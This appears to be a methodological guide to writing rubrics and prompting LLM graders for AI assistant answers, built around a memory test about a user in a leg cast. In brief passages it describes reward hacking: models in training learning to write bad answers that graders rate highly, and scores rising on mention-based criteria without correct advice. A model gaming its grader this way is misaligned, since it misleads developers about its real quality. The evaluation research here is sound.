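An instruction to fail anything doubtful also sets a threshold, even without a number. If the grader takes it to mean that it must be 95% sure before passing a response, then a false positive counts as 19 times as bad as a false negative. Anyone who writes such a prompt should check that they agree with that ratio.

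The rule works only if the grader's probabilities are accurate. If people accept just 70% of the answers that the grader gives a probability of 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 will let through answers that it should reject. The probabilities can also become less accurate during training as the model learns to write bad answers that the grader rates highly, so developers need to keep checking the probabilities against human verdicts.

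The rule is meant for decisions about individual answers, and it can badly distort an average. If each of 100 answers has a 0.6 probability of being acceptable, a threshold of 0.8 gives a score of 0% and a threshold of 0.2 gives 100%, while people would accept about 60%. Averaging the probabilities, or correcting the score using a sample that people have checked, gives a better estimate of how often a model succeeds.

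## Deciding when an answer must state what it relies on

The best argument for a strict grader is that a system might answer "Take a taxi" without recalling the user's leg cast. This matters when the aim is to measure memory.

Suppose a system answers 100 requests that each depend on a fact from an earlier conversation. It uses the fact in 50 answers, and all 50 give suitable advice. In the other 50, it gives suitable advice 20% of the time, by luck. People would accept 60 answers, but the 10 lucky ones are not evidence of memory. Luck distorts low scores most, since a system that never used its memory would still score 20%. Systems can also score well because their usual advice happens to suit the test. For example, a system that recommended a taxi to everyone would pass every test about injured commuters.

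A criterion that requires a mention of the cast prevents most of this, because a system that doesn't know about the cast is very unlikely to mention it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) measured how rare such guesses are by asking four models 1,000 direct questions about invented users, such as whether the user has seasonal allergies, without any conversation history. The models passed between 0.4% and 2.7% of the questions. By type of fact, the rates ranged from 1.2% for preferences that go against stereotypes to 9.0% for emotional matters, where a sympathetic guess is sometimes right. Lucky advice is probably more common than these lucky guesses, because advice can fit a fact without identifying it.

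This protection can also make the score too low. If the system in the example mentioned the fact in only 30 of the 50 answers that used it, a statement criterion would give it 30%, which is 20 points below the 50% of answers in which it used its memory. The outcome criterion's score is 10 points too high.

An answer can also contain the expected content by chance. Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, had two people check a model's grades on questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of assistants' long-term memory. In five answers to one question, the assistant wrote that it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that included the reference answer. The grader accepted these answers under the benchmark's rubric, but the people rejected them. In a random sample of 100 answers, the grader and the people agreed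 on 92 of the 99 with definite verdicts, and the people were stricter in six of the seven disagreements. A mention is therefore good evidence of memory only if the answer presents it as something known about this user, as in "because of your cast", rather than as general advice such as "people with injuries may prefer a taxi".

### Measuring luck with a control run

The alternative is to keep the outcome criterion and measure luck separately with a control run, in which the same system answers the same requests without the relevant history and the same grader applies the same criterion. Any answer that passes in this run does so without knowledge of that history.

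Let *p* be the share of answers that pass with the history, *g* the share that pass without it, and *u* the share in which the system used the knowledge. If every answer that uses the knowledge passes, and the rest pass at the rate *g*, then

$$p = u + (1-u)g, \quad\text{so}\quad u = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

With *p* = 0.60 and *g* = 0.20, *u* is 0.40/0.80 = 0.50, as in the example. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with *g* in place of chance agreement. With 100 requests in each run, the 95% confidence interval for *u* is roughly 0.37 to 0.63 (own calculation), so a small test gives only a rough estimate.

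The main assumption is that a system that fails to use the knowledge is as likely to pass as it would be with no history. This can go wrong in several ways:

- The system may use its memory mainly on requests that are easy, or hard, to pass by luck. Suppose luck passes 40% of one half of the requests and none of the other half. If the system uses its memory only on the half where luck never works, the formula gives 0.63 instead of 0.50. If it uses its memory only on the other half, the formula gives 0.38 (own calculation). Estimating *u* separately for each type of request reduces this error.
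- An incomplete memory can be worse than none. A system that remembers the daily bike ride but not the cast will probably recommend cycling, while one with no history might recommend a taxi. When a test is about a changed fact, the control run should therefore remove only the new fact.
- The grader's own errors affect both runs. If it rejects one in six acceptable answers, *p* falls to 0.50 and *g* to 0.17, and the formula gives 0.40. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with 5/6, the share of knowledge-based answers that the grader passes, restores the correct 0.50 (own calculation).

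Knight and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on 75 questions. An assistant answered 23 correctly from summaries of old conversations alone, and 50 correctly with as many of the original passages as would fit. By the formula, the share that benefited from the passages is 27/52, or 52% (own calculation). But the question-by-question results show that the passages corrected 30 of the 52 wrong answers (58%) and spoiled 3 of the 23 right ones. The formula does not account for such losses separately, so it is better to compare the runs question by question than by their totals alone. The 23 correct answers were also not all luck, because the summaries contained some of the facts.

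A control run is much less informative about individual answers. For each of 150 passages, Knight and colleagues generated eight answers with the passage and eight without it, and called the passage helpful if it raised the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. The margin of error crossed that threshold for all 40 passages that they could definitely label helpful.

### Testing knowledge and its use separately

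A developer can also get evidence of memory by asking for the fact in a separate question. Feng and colleagues test 1,000 facts about 50 invented users in two independent sessions. The Know test is a direct question about the fact, and the Act test is a request whose answer should depend on it, such as a request for spring weekend activities from a user with a pollen allergy. When users had stated the facts outright, GPT-4o passed 99.0% of the Know tests but only 37.7% of the Act tests. The direct question provides the evidence of memory that a statement criterion is meant to provide, so the advice does not have to state the fact.

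In the Act test, the grader compares the system's answer with one from the same model without memory. The system's answer passes if it takes the fact into account in a way the other does not, whether or not it mentions the fact. The grader's verdicts agreed with the majority of three annotators almost as well on the Act test (kappa 0.84) as on the Know test (0.91), so a model can judge unstated use fairly reliably. The prompt identified which answer came from the system with memory, which could have biased the grader, but hiding this for 200 pairs changed only 10 verdicts, five in each direction.

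Comparing each answer with a no-memory answer can wrongly fail a system in cases like the taxi. If the model without memory also recommends a taxi, the two answers do not differ, so the grader has to fail the system even if the system remembered the cast.

The comparison does not fully rule out luck either, because two answers can differ by chance in a way that suits the fact. When users mentioned facts only in passing, the memory system Zep passed 10.8% of the Act tests and 2.3% of the Know tests, so at least 85 of its 108 Act passes involved facts it failed to recall when asked (own calculation). Some of these passes may reflect real memory, since a system can retrieve a fact for one request and miss it for another.

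Claude 4.6 Sonnet shows the same pattern. Of 252 preferences that went against stereotypes and came up only in passing, it recalled 125 and passed the Act test on 63 of those (50%). It also passed on 35 of the 127 it did not recall (28%). If those 35 passes were all luck, the share of recalled preferences that shaped the advice would be 32% by the formula, instead of 50% (own calculation).

Feng and colleagues did not measure how often an answer on the Act test suits the fact by chance, because they reasoned that this would mean comparing the no-memory answer with itself. But they could have given the system another user's history, graded its new answer in the usual way, and counted the passes.

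### Choosing requests that are hard to pass by luck

Luck matters less if few answers written without the fact would happen to suit it. Hu and colleagues filtered 10,191 requests from real group chats by having a model answer each one twice, with and without the group's earlier messages. They kept a request only if the history supplied group-specific information that materially improved the answer, which removed 2,265 requests (22%). They also dropped individual facts that made no difference to the answer.

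Their grader still requires replies to state each remembered fact. This requirement is a second guard against replies that fit a fact by luck, and it causes many of the grader's false negatives. It is not entirely redundant, because one fact can get a request through the filter while a reply fits another fact by luck. The filter may also favour requests whose good answers state facts, since it checks the answer for group-specific information. "Take a taxi" contains none, so a request like the commuting one might not have passed.

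Chao and colleagues had human reviewers edit planning requests that were "so open-ended that the target memory is unnecessary" or so specific that they revealed the change. They also had a model check the timing of each request. For example, a cast worn for six weeks should not affect a request made three months later, when cycling may be fine again.

Manual editing requires reviewers to guess how a system would answer without the fact. This is difficult with the commuting request, because a taxi is an obvious suggestion for a mandatory meeting, even from a system that has no record of the cast. A better request might be for ways to fit some exercise into tomorrow's journey to the office. Without the cast on record, a system would probably recommend walking or cycling, so few suitable answers would be due to luck.

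Some of the benchmark's results could reflect luck. When a new fact affected the old one only indirectly, GPT-5.4 passed 9.0% of the direct questions and 17.0% of the planning questions. So at least 16 of its 200 plans passed even though it had not recognised the change when asked directly (own calculation). Chao and colleagues suggest that recognising a change and adapting to it are partly independent abilities, but lucky plans would produce the same pattern. However, luck cannot be common for every system, because Llama-3.3-70B passed none of these 200 planning questions.

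If a test includes only requests whose obvious answer is wrong, its failure rate will overstate how often users get bad advice in ordinary use.

### When people need the fact in the answer

Sometimes an answer that leaves out the fact is not acceptable, however good the system's memory. A useful test is to imagine a reader who already knows that the system remembered the fact, and ask whether this reader would still want it in the answer. For the cast, usually not. In other cases the answer is yes:

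- **Warnings.** Feng and colleagues give the example of a user with a peanut allergy who asks for a Thai dish and gets a recommendation for pad thai with crushed peanuts. A dish that normally contains no peanuts would fit the allergy, but a restaurant's recipe may differ. The user also needs a reminder to check.
- **Reasons the user must check.** An assistant's memory may be out of date. "Take a taxi, since you're still in a cast" allows a user whose cast came off yesterday to correct the assistant. An explanation is also necessary when the request assumes something false. A user who asks for a scenic cycling route and is simply told to take a taxi will not know why.
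- **Changed details that others rely on.** In the trip-planning chat from Hu and colleagues, a reminder to book tickets that left out the new departure date could lead some travellers to book for the wrong day.

In these cases, a criterion that requires the statement measures part of the answer's quality, so it does not create a rubric error. In others, the statement can make an answer worse. If the user asks for a message telling a client when to expect them, mentioning the cast would disclose medical information for no reason.

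### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide whether the score should measure the quality of the advice or the use of a particular fact. If only quality matters, use an outcome criterion and ignore luck, because lucky advice helps the user just as much.
2. Require a statement wherever the reader needs the fact, such as a warning or a changed date.
3. For all other facts, use an outcome criterion. If the score should measure memory, add a control run. If *g* is 5% or less, luck makes little difference. At *p* = 0.60, it would lower the estimate by only about 2 points (own calculation).
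4. If *g* is higher, rewrite the requests that pass most often without the history, or report *u* alongside *p*.
5. If a control run is impossible, for example because only old transcripts survive, use a statement criterion and describe the score as the share of answers that openly used the fact. The system may have used it more often.

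## Writing criteria that accept more than one good answer

Every criterion in this rubric for the commuting request sounds reasonable. The pass mark is 7 points out of 10.

| Criterion | Points | A: Take a taxi, because of your cast | B: Take a taxi | C: Cycle | D: A list of every transport option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the leg cast | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests a ride-hailing app | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
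| Gives at least two options | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Only answer D passes, although it doesn't help the user. Answer B gets the same score as an answer that advises someone in a leg cast to cycle. A grader that applied the rubric perfectly would give the same scores, so the rubric has to change. The first five steps below are for rewriting the criteria, and the last two are for testing them.

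### Step 1: Write down what would make an answer unacceptable

An answer to the commuting request can fail mainly by recommending transport that would not get someone in a leg cast to the office on time, or by leaving the user to work out what to do. Good answers are harder to list, because they include a taxi, a lift from a colleague, a relative's car and perhaps a bus.

Chen and colleagues argue that when a task has many valid answers, the possible errors tend to be fewer and easier to list. They draw on *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which proposes scoring an output by how few detectable errors it contains. The paper argues that criteria derived from a single reference answer are either too generic or so specific that they penalise valid alternatives. Its test, however, was on virtual try-on, in which a model generates a picture of a person wearing a chosen garment. Errors in advice may be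 harder to list, since a business plan, for example, can go wrong in too many ways to list.

Scoring by mistakes alone also has two practical problems. First, an answer such as "It depends" can avoid every listed mistake by committing to nothing. Second, graders apply penalty criteria badly. Hu and colleagues' grader reported about twice as many mistakes as people confirmed, and even human experts agreed poorly with one another on the penalty criteria in *MA-Bench*.

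The list of mistakes is still a good starting point, because the author can turn most of them into positive criteria. "Recommends cycling" becomes "every way of travelling the answer recommends suits someone in a leg cast". This avoids the reversed scoring that confused the planners in *MA-Bench*. If a criterion has to stay negative, it should describe something the answer does rather than something it leaves out. The grading prompt in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) defines a pitfall as "a mistake or omission". Under that definition, an author could list "does not mention the cast" as a pitfall, and B would lose points for the same reason as before.

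User complaints are a good source of mistakes to penalize. Hu and colleagues sorted their 97 complaints into five kinds of mistake, such as using an outdated value or contradicting a settled plan. They add a penalty for a mistake to a request's rubric only when that mistake is possible for the request. For example, they penalize contradicting a plan only if the group had settled a plan relevant to the request.

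A rubric should also specify which mistakes are fatal. *SoK* describes a Polish study in which a model graded three model-written judgments for a professional law exam, using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. *SoK* recommends defining such errors in advance, although nobody has tested whether this would have caught the three failures.

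### Step 2: Replace "mentions X" with the outcome

When a criterion requires the answer to mention a fact, its author can ask what a good answer would do differently because of that fact. If the user has a leg in a cast, for example, the outcome criterion is that the answer recommends a way to travel without pedalling or walking far. The rubric still requires the answer to state the fact only when the reader needs to be told it, as with a warning or a changed date.

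Published advice on writing rubrics supports this step only in part. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on rubrics for training models, warns against rubrics whose criteria all have the form "the response mentions A". *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning to the model that writes its rubrics, but also tells that model to write a criterion for every element of a perfect response, including supporting details and reasons. Under a rubric written that way, B would lose marks for every reason it leaves out.

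Criteria that reward a mention are also easy to satisfy without giving good advice. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a model can meet them by listing relevant content without checking whether it is correct, which is how D earns its points. During their training runs, scores rose a lot on criteria that reward the presence of something but stayed flat or fell on criteria that check correctness or forbid something.

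An outcome criterion can still be too narrow. For example, "Recommends a taxi" rejects a response that suggests a lift from a colleague. *SoK* similarly argues that a law exam rubric that gives credit only for a particular result penalises defensible alternatives and rewards guessing. The criterion should describe a property that all good results share.

A criterion should also contain the facts the grader needs. Shen and colleagues recommend writing each criterion so that a grader can apply it without looking anything up, and they forbid their own grader to use outside knowledge. A criterion for the commuting request should therefore state that the user will be in a leg cast for at least six more weeks, and that someone in a leg cast can ride in a car but can't cycle.

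### Step 3: Give the outcome and the statement separate weights

When both the action and the statement matter, each should have its own criterion. For example, the user with a peanut allergy who wants a Thai dish needs both a dish without peanuts and a reminder to check with the restaurant. If one criterion covers both, an answer that gives a safe dish but forgets the reminder earns nothing, whereas with two criteria it still earns the points for the dish. *Chasing the Tail* likewise advises splitting most criteria that contain the word "and".

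The weights should prevent an optional statement from deciding whether an answer passes. Let *W* be the total number of points, *O* the points for optional criteria and *w*<sub>min</sub> the smallest weight of any required criterion. If there are no penalties or half marks, the pass mark *T* should satisfy

$$W - w_{min} < T \le W - O$$

The right-hand side lets an answer pass without any optional points, and the left-hand side prevents optional points from making up for a missing requirement. Both can hold only if the optional criteria together are worth less than the requirement worth the fewest points.

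Splitting criteria can also lead a rubric to punish one mistake twice. A rubric does this if it withholds points because cycling does not suit the user and then deducts more for recommending cycling. *Chasing the Tail* advises against this, and German examination law forbids the related practice of penalising later steps that are wrong only because of an earlier error.

### Step 4: List known alternatives and say what to do with others

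German law forbids examiners from marking a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently with good reasons, although a weakly argued solution may earn fewer points. Graders that rely on a reference solution have trouble applying this rule. *SoK* reports that on one set of German cases, the model grader disagreed with people most on presentation and on results reached by a different path from the reference solution.

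Examination boards have simple conventions for listing alternative answers. In science papers, AQA, an English board, separates acceptable answers with "or" or a slash, and writes "any two from" above a longer list. A bold "and" means the student must give both parts, and underlining marks essential wording. Markers can therefore accept paraphrases of all other wording, whereas many rubrics for model graders leave it unclear whether a paraphrase is acceptable.

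Shen and colleagues recommend naming every acceptable answer. For example, a criterion that accepts any winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics should list all three. This works when the list is complete, but some tasks, such as planning how to get to a meeting, have too many good answers to list. Mark schemes for open questions often include a line such as "any other valid response" to allow for this.

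That line relies on examiners who can recognise a valid response and ask a colleague when they are unsure. Under AQA's *Mark scheme* (2023) for a school history paper, each examiner studies a number of students' answers before marking begins, and the examiners agree how to treat alternatives that the scheme does not cover. Anyone who later meets an unusual answer must refer it to the lead writer. A model grader needs a similar procedure, so the rubric should specify which unlisted answers to accept and which to send to a person.

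For longer answers, boards also use levels of response, as AQA's *Mark scheme* for A-level law does. Each level describes the general quality of an answer, and the examiner chooses the best fit. This method can credit answers nobody foresaw but relies more on the examiner's judgement. *SoK* objects to letting graders award points on overall impression, because a second grader cannot check them. As a compromise, it suggests reserving up to about a tenth of the points for merits the rubric did not foresee, with a written reason each time. That would be too few points for an answer that took a wholly unexpected approach, so *SoK* would send such answers to the examiner.

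Different paths can also require different steps. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for choosing a suitable way to travel and 6 for advice about parking, which matters only if someone drives the user to work and parks there. An answer recommending a taxi would earn at most 4 out of 10. Without the parking criteria, it could earn 4 out of 4. *SoK* warns that in an exam this gives a shorter performance full marks, and recommends that the examiner set a rule for the total. For advice, full marks are usually right, because a plan that avoids the parking problem is no worse for being shorter.

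Another approach is to give valid alternatives a separate criterion. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), on mathematics problems, has separate types of criteria for recommended steps, common mistakes and valid alternative approaches ("BONUS" items). An answer that earns the bonus but loses the points for the recommended steps may still score lower than a conventional answer, so the rubric's author needs to check that both approaches can earn the same total.

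### Step 5: Define "too generic" by a test

Chao and colleagues' prompt does not define "too generic, vague", so a grader could apply these words to B. A better test is whether the user could act on the answer without first working out which option is suitable. B passes this test, and so does "Take a taxi or ask a colleague for a lift", since either would do, but D and "It depends on your situation" fail.

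The criterion for a restaurant recommendation might be whether the user could find the place, and for a research plan, whether a colleague could start the first experiment. Counting details is a poor substitute for criteria like these. Shen and colleagues give "The response should list exactly three examples" as a model of an objective criterion, and graders would probably agree on whether a response meets it. But unless the user asked for three examples, good answers that give two would fail.

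### The rewritten commuting rubric

These five steps lead to the following rubric. The pass mark is still 7.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every way of travelling that the answer recommends would get someone in a leg cast to the office in time for the meeting | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The user could act on the answer without first working out which option is suitable | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
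| Optional: the answer gives its reason, so that the user can correct it if the cast has come off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The first criterion needs some notes for the grader:

- The office is ten miles away, and the user will be in a leg cast for at least six more weeks. Someone in a leg cast can ride in a vehicle but can't cycle or walk far.
- Accept a taxi, a ride-hailing app or a lift. Accept a bus or train unless the user's history shows a long walk to the stop.
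- The answer does not have to mention the cast.
- If the answer lists an option without ruling it out, treat the option as recommended. If the answer recommends nothing, the criterion is not met.
- Send any other solution to a person, such as asking to join the meeting by video.

A and B now pass, and C and D fail. C is bad advice but still earns 4 points because it is clear. The pass mark of 7 satisfies the inequality in step 3, since 10 − 4 < 7 < 10 − 1.

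### Step 6: Test whether each criterion is necessary

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, automate a test that a careful author could also carry out by hand. It has three stages:

1. A model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion but meets the rest of the rubric.
2. The model makes the smallest edit that brings this answer into line with the criterion.
3. A model that does not see the rubric compares the two versions. If the edited one is no better, the criterion is unnecessary.

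One way to test a criterion is to edit an answer that meets it so that the answer no longer does, then check whether the answer got worse. Yang and colleagues use this test too, but show how it can mislead. In their example, the task is to pick the prime from four numbers, and the proposed criterion requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. Removing the steps from a good answer leaves only "Answer: (C)", which is worse because it has no justification, so the criterion looks necessary. But an answer written from scratch can justify the choice in one step, by observing that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, and splitting that explanation into two steps does not improve it.

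They measured how often the resulting rubrics ranked the better of two answers higher, averaged over nine sets of questions:

| How the rubric was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A model writes it in one go | 71.1% |
| Each criterion tested by removing it from an answer | 76.1% |
| Each criterion tested by adding it to an alternative answer | 77.3% |
| Both tests | 79.2% |

Reading a rubric is a poor way to find its faults, at least for models. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues took 200 rubrics from each of three benchmarks and added one plausible but harmful criterion to each rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then had to pick the better version. It was right 72%, 40% and 38% of the time when it read the rubrics, with ties counting as half, and 84%, 91% and 73% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy them.

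None of this directly shows that the test reduces false negatives. A rubric that wrongly fails two good answers can still rank them correctly, so ranking accuracy would not reveal those errors. The comparison also depends on a model's judgement, and a model biased towards detail may keep an unnecessary criterion.

The commuting request shows another limit of the test. The best answer that avoids a ride-hailing app might be to book a taxi by phone. Changing "phone" to "app" does not improve that answer, so the criterion requiring an app should be dropped. Adding "because of your cast" to B might improve it slightly, since the user could then correct an outdated memory. That criterion would pass the test, although people accept B without the phrase. The author should therefore also ask whether the unedited answer was already acceptable and, if it was, make the criterion optional. Whoever compares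 the answers must also know about the cast. Yang and colleagues' comparison uses only the task, so for a memory test the task would have to include the relevant history.

### Step 7: Try the rubric on answers that people have accepted

The last step is to test the rubric on varied answers that people accepted without seeing it, including short and long answers and several different solutions. A person should do this grading, so that a model's mistakes are not mistaken for flaws in the rubric. When an accepted answer fails, the author should loosen the criterion it failed, make it optional or delete it.

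Shen and colleagues found that seeing sample answers helps a model write better rubrics. They tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers:

| Rubric | GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better answer |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% |
| Written with eight sample answers | 66.8% |
| Shen and colleagues' full method | 73.3% |

A rubric written from the request alone was worse than no rubric. Sample answers helped less consistently on a second benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 67.1% with no rubric and 64.7% with one written from samples. A version of the full method with equal weights scored 70.0% on JudgeBench with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 57.4% with samples from GPT-4o alone. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which used other models and averaged scores over JudgeBench and two other benchmarks, the equal-weights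 version was barely better than a rubric written in one go (71.6% against 71.1%).

Shen and colleagues use the samples for a different purpose from the one proposed here. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, their method adds narrower ones. This helps to rank good answers, but a pass mark requires criteria that nearly all good answers meet. They also tell the rubric writer that a model should fail about half of the criteria, and *Chasing the Tail* recommends the same. With such a rubric and a pass mark of 7 out of 10, a typical answer would fail even if people were happy with it.

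In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted a sales email to online shops that was as short as possible. The first rubric had 7 criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical jargon. The final rubric had 30, and required an analogy, a reference to a well-known company or study, and specific technologies such as caching. No short email could satisfy them all. In another example, a trick question whose answer is simply 10 apples, the method added a criterion for a "creative interpretation of the scenario".

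Shen and colleagues recognise that their method can split criteria too finely. They filter out duplicates and stop when too many proposals are redundant or invalid, but neither safeguard checks whether an answer needs to meet a criterion. Another filter removes criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. They warn that this filter can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, which is a particular risk for answers like B.

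*C2* (2026) found a milder version of the same problem. It trained a model to write rubrics that distinguish better answers from worse ones, then compared 80 of the trained model's rubrics with 80 from the untrained model. The share with ambiguous criteria fell from 33.8% to 5.0%, but the share with too many constraints rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. The increase is only five rubrics, so it may be due to chance.

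The rubric's author should also test it on answers that people rejected. Otherwise, it is easy to loosen the criteria until everything passes. *SoK* proposes useful checks for this. An empty answer or one that only copies the facts should score near zero, padding should not raise a score, a paraphrase should not change it, and a defensible alternative should keep its credit.

If the rubric changes after grading has started, the grader needs to regrade earlier answers with the new version. Finding no false negatives in a small sample is only weak evidence that the rubric accepts good answers. If 20 acceptable answers all pass, the rubric could still be rejecting up to about 14% of acceptable answers of the same kind (own calculation, 95% confidence).

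### What looser criteria cost

Looser criteria let in some bad answers. Suppose people accept 60 of 100 answers. A strict rubric wrongly rejects 12 of these and wrongly accepts 2 others, giving a score of 50. A looser version wrongly rejects 3 and wrongly accepts 8, giving a score of 65. Errors fall from 14 to 11, but the score is now too high instead of too low. Of the 15 extra passes, 6 are mistakes. A higher score after loosening therefore doesn't show that the rubric has improved, so the rubric's author has to check the new passes against human verdicts.

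Criteria that leave more to judgement can also reduce agreement between graders. In one study of law exams that *SoK* reviews, 15 or 16 examiners marked each of 15 German exam scripts using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. In another study, the spread was 5.25 points among examiners without a points scheme and 2.94 among a second group who had one.

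Model graders agree with experts less often on loosely defined qualities. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, models and experts compared research plans on several criteria. Individual models agreed with the majority of experts 78–84% of the time on which plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% on which was clearer to execute.

But more agreement is not always an improvement. Two graders will almost always agree on whether an answer contains the word "cast", but requiring that word rejects B. *SoK* notes that coarser verdicts can also raise agreement merely by discarding information.

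A rubric author can often accept more answers without making the criterion vaguer. The rewritten rubric allows any suitable way to travel, but its notes cover cases graders would otherwise disagree on, such as whether listing an option counts as recommending it. Graders may still disagree about how long a walk to the bus stop is too long for someone in a cast. If that happens often, the author can add a maximum distance to the notes.

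## Instructing the grader and combining its verdicts

Even with a fixed rubric, error rates depend on the grader's prompt, what the grader receives besides the answer, and how the developer combines its verdicts.

### Strict and lenient prompts

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models grade two university computer-science exams using several alternative short preambles, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The first exam, on computer vision, had 570 students and the second, on machine learning, had 1,038. Two people had marked every script. On the first exam their totals differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average.

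The neutral preamble described the grader as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict preamble described the grader as harsh, told it to award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and added, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Two others, "rigorous" and "exacting", told the grader to be precise but did not tell it to withhold credit. The table shows how far, on average, the grader's total was from the mean of the two human totals on the first exam.

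| Grader | Neutral | Rigorous | Exacting | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 3.92 | 4.58 | 5.75 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 | 3.06 | 3.33 | 3.78 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 | 2.74 | 3.72 | 9.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.52 | 4.69 | 6.74 | 13.52 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 6.15 | 7.04 | 26.03 |

Under the strict preamble, 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had an average error of 8 points or more. Three of them gave nearly every student zero. Commercial models did better, but their errors also grew, from 2.43 to 4.43 for GPT-5.5 and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Claude Opus 5.

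The instructions to withhold credit caused the large increase in error, not the harsh tone. Changing only one adjective in the neutral preamble to "harsh" raised Mistral-Small-24B's error from 3.66 to 4.23. Calling the grader "fair" but keeping the two instructions about credit produced an error of 25.05. The sentence forbidding partial credit was enough on its own to make this model stop grading.

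One possible reason is that the grader could not tell whether the students' code ran, because it received the code without the output and nobody executed it. A grader told to withhold credit unless the code runs may fail everything it cannot verify. This explanation is untested. A grader told to give credit only if the assistant remembered the cast would have the same problem with "Take a taxi", since that answer doesn't show whether the assistant remembered.

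Some graders also contradicted themselves. For one student's answer, which both human markers gave 12 out of 12, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B listed partial marks that added up to 10 but returned a score of 0. A developer can prevent this by asking only for the verdict on each item and adding up the points in code.

**A lenient preamble helps only a grader that is too strict.** GPT-5.4 under-marked the first exam by 4.45 points on average, and a lenient preamble cut its error from 4.69 to 2.69. On the second exam, which was worth about 65 points, the same preamble raised its error from 4.30 to 8.30 and left its marks 7.94 points too high. Flash-Lite's error rose even more, from 7.53 under the neutral preamble to 17.86 under the lenient one.

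The strict preamble had the opposite pattern. It improved none of the 17 open-weight models on the first exam but seven on the second, where most of them had marked too generously under the neutral prompt. The stricter prompts for military planning briefs and website recommendations probably helped for the same reason. A developer therefore needs to know whether a grader is too harsh or too generous on a task before changing its strictness.

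Training can make a grader much less sensitive to such wording. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small models on about 3,900 human-marked answers from both exams. After that, the strict, rigorous and exacting preambles raised the average error by at most 0.32 points.

Evidence for leniency from mathematics exams is more limited. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six models grade about 28 students' answers to seven questions. Their baseline policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. This proved too harsh in preliminary grading, so they added a liberal policy that gives credit for valid ideas even when the notation or presentation is imperfect.

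The liberal policy reduced every model's average error on the total score, by between 2.9 and 5.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error, 8.00, down from 12.66. That is still large, because the human totals spanned only about 30 points (own calculation). The paper reports the size of the errors but not their direction, so it doesn't show how far the liberal policy raised scores or whether it raised some students' scores too much.

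The same model's correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, which suggests it became worse at ranking students. But with 28 students, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.26 to 0.78 and −0.04 to 0.63 (own calculation), so the drop may be due to chance. Correlations for the other models mostly changed little.

Sapkota and Murshed warn that a liberal grader may give credit for reasoning that is not there. Their suggested prompt forbids this and requires evidence from the student's response. The rule suits mathematics, where the reasoning is part of the answer. "Take a taxi" can still pass under this rule if the criterion concerns only the recommended action, because the grader can quote the recommendation as evidence. But if the grader looks for evidence that the assistant reasoned about the cast, it will fail a good answer.

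### What the grader sees

A grader needs a description of the user's circumstances to check advice against them. Whether it also needs a reference answer depends on the task.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested references on questions with clear correct answers, mainly in business and finance. Experts judged 1,200 responses, and the researchers measured how well model graders agreed with them. These are the graders' results on the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly:

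| Reference given to the grader | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

A good reference helped even when the grader could answer the question correctly, and it helped more when the grader could not. When GPT-4o chose the correct response from a pair, using its own answers as references gave a kappa of 0.86 on questions it could answer correctly and 0.16 on those it could not. Current models would answer more of these questions correctly than the older models tested, but the same problem can arise on questions at the limit of what they can answer.

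A wrong reference answer can turn correct responses into false negatives, and errors in references are not rare. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

A correct reference plan can still mislead a grader, because it shows only one of many good solutions. Removing the reference does not always help, though. When Habibullah and colleagues took the reference solution away from Flash-Lite, it went from under-marking the first exam by 1.78 points to over-marking it by 3.30, and its overall error grew. Without the solution, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had been marking far too low, became more accurate on the first exam and slightly less accurate on the second.

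In the commuting example, the grader can get the facts from the criterion's notes, without a model answer. If the developer includes a sample answer, such as getting a lift from a colleague, the prompt should describe it as one of several acceptable answers.

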